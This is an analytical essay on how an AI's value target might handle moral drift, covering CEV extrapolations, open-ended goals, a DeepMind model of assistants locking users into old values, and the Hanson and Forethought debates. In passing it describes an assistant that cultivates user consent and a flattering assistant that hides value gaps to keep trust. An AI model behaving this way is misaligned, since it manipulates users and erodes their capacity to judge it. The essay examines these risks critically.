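Yudkowsky considered giving a veto to one broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome of the extrapolation and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure the scheme needed one, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers running the scheme with such a veto. He would not want them to look ahead and discover that everyone ended up an atheist, because they might then interfere.

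One could explain the result to the starting person before they vote. But if the explanation takes ten years of education, they will no longer be the same person when they vote.

### Comparing many extrapolations

A third approach is to run the extrapolation many times. Designers could start with people of different ages, countries and religions, or with models of people from earlier centuries. They could also vary the order in which the idealised person hears the arguments, the company they hear them in and their mood. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that a CEV could survey possible starting procedures to see where each one led and whether any stood out as best.

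If the results agreed, we would know that the answer didn't depend on anything the designers had varied. This would be reassuring in cases like the two arguments about animals. Someone who treats idealised people as guides to moral truth could also take several matching results as stronger evidence of that truth than a single result, as long as each was reached independently.

Different extrapolations may share a bias. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, and each extrapolation finds it 80% of the time. If five independent extrapolations agree, the chance that they are right is about 99.9%. Now add a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes every extrapolation give the same wrong answer. If five agree, the chance that they are right falls to about 75%, and if ten agree, it is only about 49%. Ten fallible extrapolations would rarely all be right, so when they do all agree, a shared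 flaw becomes a likely explanation.

Such a flaw could have many sources. The astrologers could put a thousand different people into their simulated world, and all of them might come to believe in astrology. If one AI model simulates everybody, its assumptions could bias every result. Evolution may also have given all humans the same partiality, such as caring more about animals with large eyes. The designers couldn't detect this partiality by simulating more humans.

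Designers could reduce the risk of shared errors by having separate teams build separate simulations from different records. They could also test the comparison by planting a known error, for example by telling every idealised person that fish feel no pain. If the extrapolations then agreed that people may treat fish however they like, the designers would see that agreement is weak evidence that the extrapolations are right. However, they can plant only errors they already know about.

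If the extrapolations disagree, the designers have learned which conclusions depend on circumstances, but they still have to decide what the AI should do. They could rely on the points of agreement, with the drawbacks already described. Or they could take a vote, but the result would depend on whom they chose to extrapolate. People drawn in equal numbers from each of the past ten centuries would probably care far more about religion than people alive today.

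### Leaving the goal open

All three of these designs eventually produce an answer for the AI to act on. In the fourth, the AI keeps revising its goal as people's values change.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of human values will become inadequate for a powerful, independent AI. Data about what people choose can't show what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so no formula can rank them correctly in every case. And the AI will change the world that people wrote the statement for. Spizzirri thinks the danger begins when the statement stops updating, and that a fixed one is often good enough for a limited tool that people supervise.

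One of his examples is an AI assistant that must get its users' consent before taking important steps. At first, consent simply means that they say yes. As the assistant becomes part of their lives and wins their trust, they say yes to things they would once have refused. The old rule doesn't distinguish free consent from consent that the assistant has cultivated.

This is a convincing case against a fixed rule, but it also creates a problem for an open one. A system that shapes people's surroundings also shapes the values it later infers from them. If the assistant kept updating its goal from what users approved of, it would record the cultivated consent as a change in their values.

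The AI doesn't have to manipulate anyone for this to happen. Suppose people left to themselves would want 1 unit of quiet, and the AI builds quieter towns to please them. Children who grow up there become more sensitive to noise, so that each unit of quiet in their childhood makes them want another *k* units. Then

quiet wanted by the next generation = 1 + *k* × quiet provided to this one.

If *k* is 0.5, people will eventually want 2 units, and if it is 0.9, they will want 10. If *k* is 1 or more, they will keep wanting more for as long as the AI can supply it. The AI gives every generation exactly what it asks for, and perhaps none will regret the change.

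Designers could tell the AI not to influence people's values, but it can't help people without changing their surroundings. They could forbid it to lie to people, frighten them or addict them to anything. This would rule out the worst methods but still allow the quiet towns. A child's values also depend on schools, stories and friends, and there is no neutral upbringing that would reveal what people "really" value.

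A scheme could also let the goal move but keep pulling it back towards its starting point. In the random-walk model of moral change, the average squared distance from the starting values reaches 100s² after a thousand years. Suppose the goal takes the same random steps, but each decade the scheme first moves it a tenth of the way back. Its average squared distance from the start will then never exceed about 5.3s². Slowing the goal down, for instance by having it follow the average of the past century's values, would delay the drift, but the distance would still grow without limit.

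This pull is a weaker form of fixing the scheme to present values and shares some of its drawbacks. It holds back learning as well as drift, and after a thousand years people would be living under a goal much closer to our values than to theirs.

### A model of people and their assistants

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) studied what might happen if AI systems held people to their old values. Each AI in their model is a personal assistant that learns what its user values and, while helping them, draws them back towards what they valued in the past. The assistants don't idealise anyone's values.

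Most of the simulations had 1,000 people, each with a position on 60 value scales. At every step, people's values changed slightly at random and moved towards their friends' values, their assistant's record of their past values, and the values that would serve them best in current conditions. Those conditions usually changed gradually, but sometimes with a sudden shock. People did better the more closely their values suited the conditions.

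For one person, leaving out friends and random changes, the model is

change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*).

*V* is the person's values, *M* is the assistant's record of them, and *E* is the values that would best suit current conditions. *α* is the assistant's influence, *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its record.

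If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the person eventually trails it by a distance of *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*). With the paper's usual settings of 0.1 for *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, the person is 20*v* behind if the assistant has no influence (*α* = 0), 40*v* behind if *α* is 0.1, and 120*v* behind if *α* is 0.5. Under these assumptions, more influence always leaves the person further behind.

But the distance between the person and the assistant is *v*/*λ*, or 10*v*, no matter how strong the assistant's influence is. People in the model use an assistant more when it seems to share their values, so they have no reason to give it up as both fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". A flattering assistant could make the trap harder to escape by hiding some of the distance between itself and the person.

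In one simulation, conditions changed drastically at step 30. People with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in. But the simulation lasted only 150 steps, and the equations imply that people would eventually catch up if conditions then stayed the same, so the model shows a long delay in this case rather than a permanent lock. With *α* at 0.5, the remaining distance would take about 90 steps to halve, compared with 14 for someone without an assistant.

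The delay can spread to society. In an extended version, people's values also affect their institutions, and so the conditions they live in. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even without assistants. With *α* at 0.1 the speed falls to a third, and at 0.5 to a seventh. The researchers call this "double stagnation".

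Friends can cause a different problem by creating agreement that doesn't come from learning. Imagine two groups whose circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1. If people learn only from experience, each group reaches the value that suits it. If the groups also influence each other as strongly as experience does, they end up at about +0.33 and −0.33, and stronger influence brings them closer still. A scheme that acted only where people agreed would then act in more cases.

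The proposed remedy for lock-in is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever its user's values fit current conditions badly. The assistant must also update its record faster, or the old record will pull the user back once that influence returns.

To do this, the assistant would need to know which values suit the conditions, or find an indirect sign of them. The model also assumes that adapting to the conditions is good. If a society began to reward cruelty, a person who stayed kind would count as badly adapted, and the remedy would help her become cruel. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish useful drift from harmful drift, and that attachment to old values might protect people if a society began to abandon human rights.

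In the simulated population, nobody dies and no children grow up either, though surveys suggest that much moral change comes from one generation replacing another. The model also doesn't measure how strongly real assistants influence people's values. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and two colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. The experiment shows that AI can change minds, but giving up a false conspiracy theory is learning rather than drift.

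### What Forethought and Hanson would count as a loss

A designer who wants to tolerate some drift has to decide which outcomes would be bad enough to prevent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, builds on an earlier essay's argument that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. By this demanding standard, a future could be peaceful and comfortable and still miss most of the value it could have had. An AI that prevented disasters but otherwise acted only on universal agreement might produce such a future.

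People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. In the essay's example, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make things fly. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because engineers can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground, while people with different values may disagree about whether a society has reached the best future.

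Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection will bring everyone to the same target. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people who discover it don't feel moved to follow it. If there isn't, people who start with different values are unlikely to arrive at the same very specific values. They have more hope for partial agreement combined with trade.

Suppose most people care mainly about life on Earth, while a minority cares about filling distant galaxies with flourishing civilisations. The minority could give up its share of influence over Earth in exchange for the galaxies, and both groups would get most of what they want. Such trades can succeed even if drift has permanently divided people's values. But they favour those who have something to offer, and animals and future generations can't bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that some people might extort concessions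 by threatening to create things others find terrible.

The economist Robin Hanson is less troubled by change in itself. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) replies to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. By Hanson's summary, they argue that knowing how selection or training formed a mind doesn't let us predict what it will want later. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, for example, and they went on to invent artificial sweeteners. They conclude that a powerful AI would probably want strange things, kill us to get them, and have little joy or value in its own life.

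Hanson thinks this argument would also apply to our human descendants, because selection and training will change them too. If it were sound, we would have to fear any large group of descendants who differed from us. Some people answered that AI will change faster, or that human desires are harder to reshape. Hanson replied that culture can also change people's values quickly and makes them quite easy to mould.

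He thinks that joy is probably common among possible minds, that a mind's training gives us some evidence of what it will want, and that people may be able to keep influencing their successors for a long time. If he is right about joy, descendants with unfamiliar values could still have lives worth living. He would presumably count it as a loss if they were joyless or killed everyone weaker than themselves, but not if they merely stopped sharing our values.

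In a discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for artificial sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gave animals a rough way to detect useful food and new substances were likely to trigger it by mistake. Erich Grunewald answered that this kind of reasoning wouldn't have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Designers may therefore be able to guard in advance against some kinds of drift, such as people's attraction to ever stronger versions of things they already like, but not against changes as hard to foresee as monasteries would have been in the Stone Age.

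Suppose that in a thousand years our descendants are happy and peaceful, but have no interest in friendship and see it much as we see duelling. Hanson might regret little about this. Moorhouse and MacAskill could consider it a great loss if a world with friendship would have been far better. Someone who defines "right" by the values of 2026 would regret the loss of friendship itself, even though nobody alive then would miss it.
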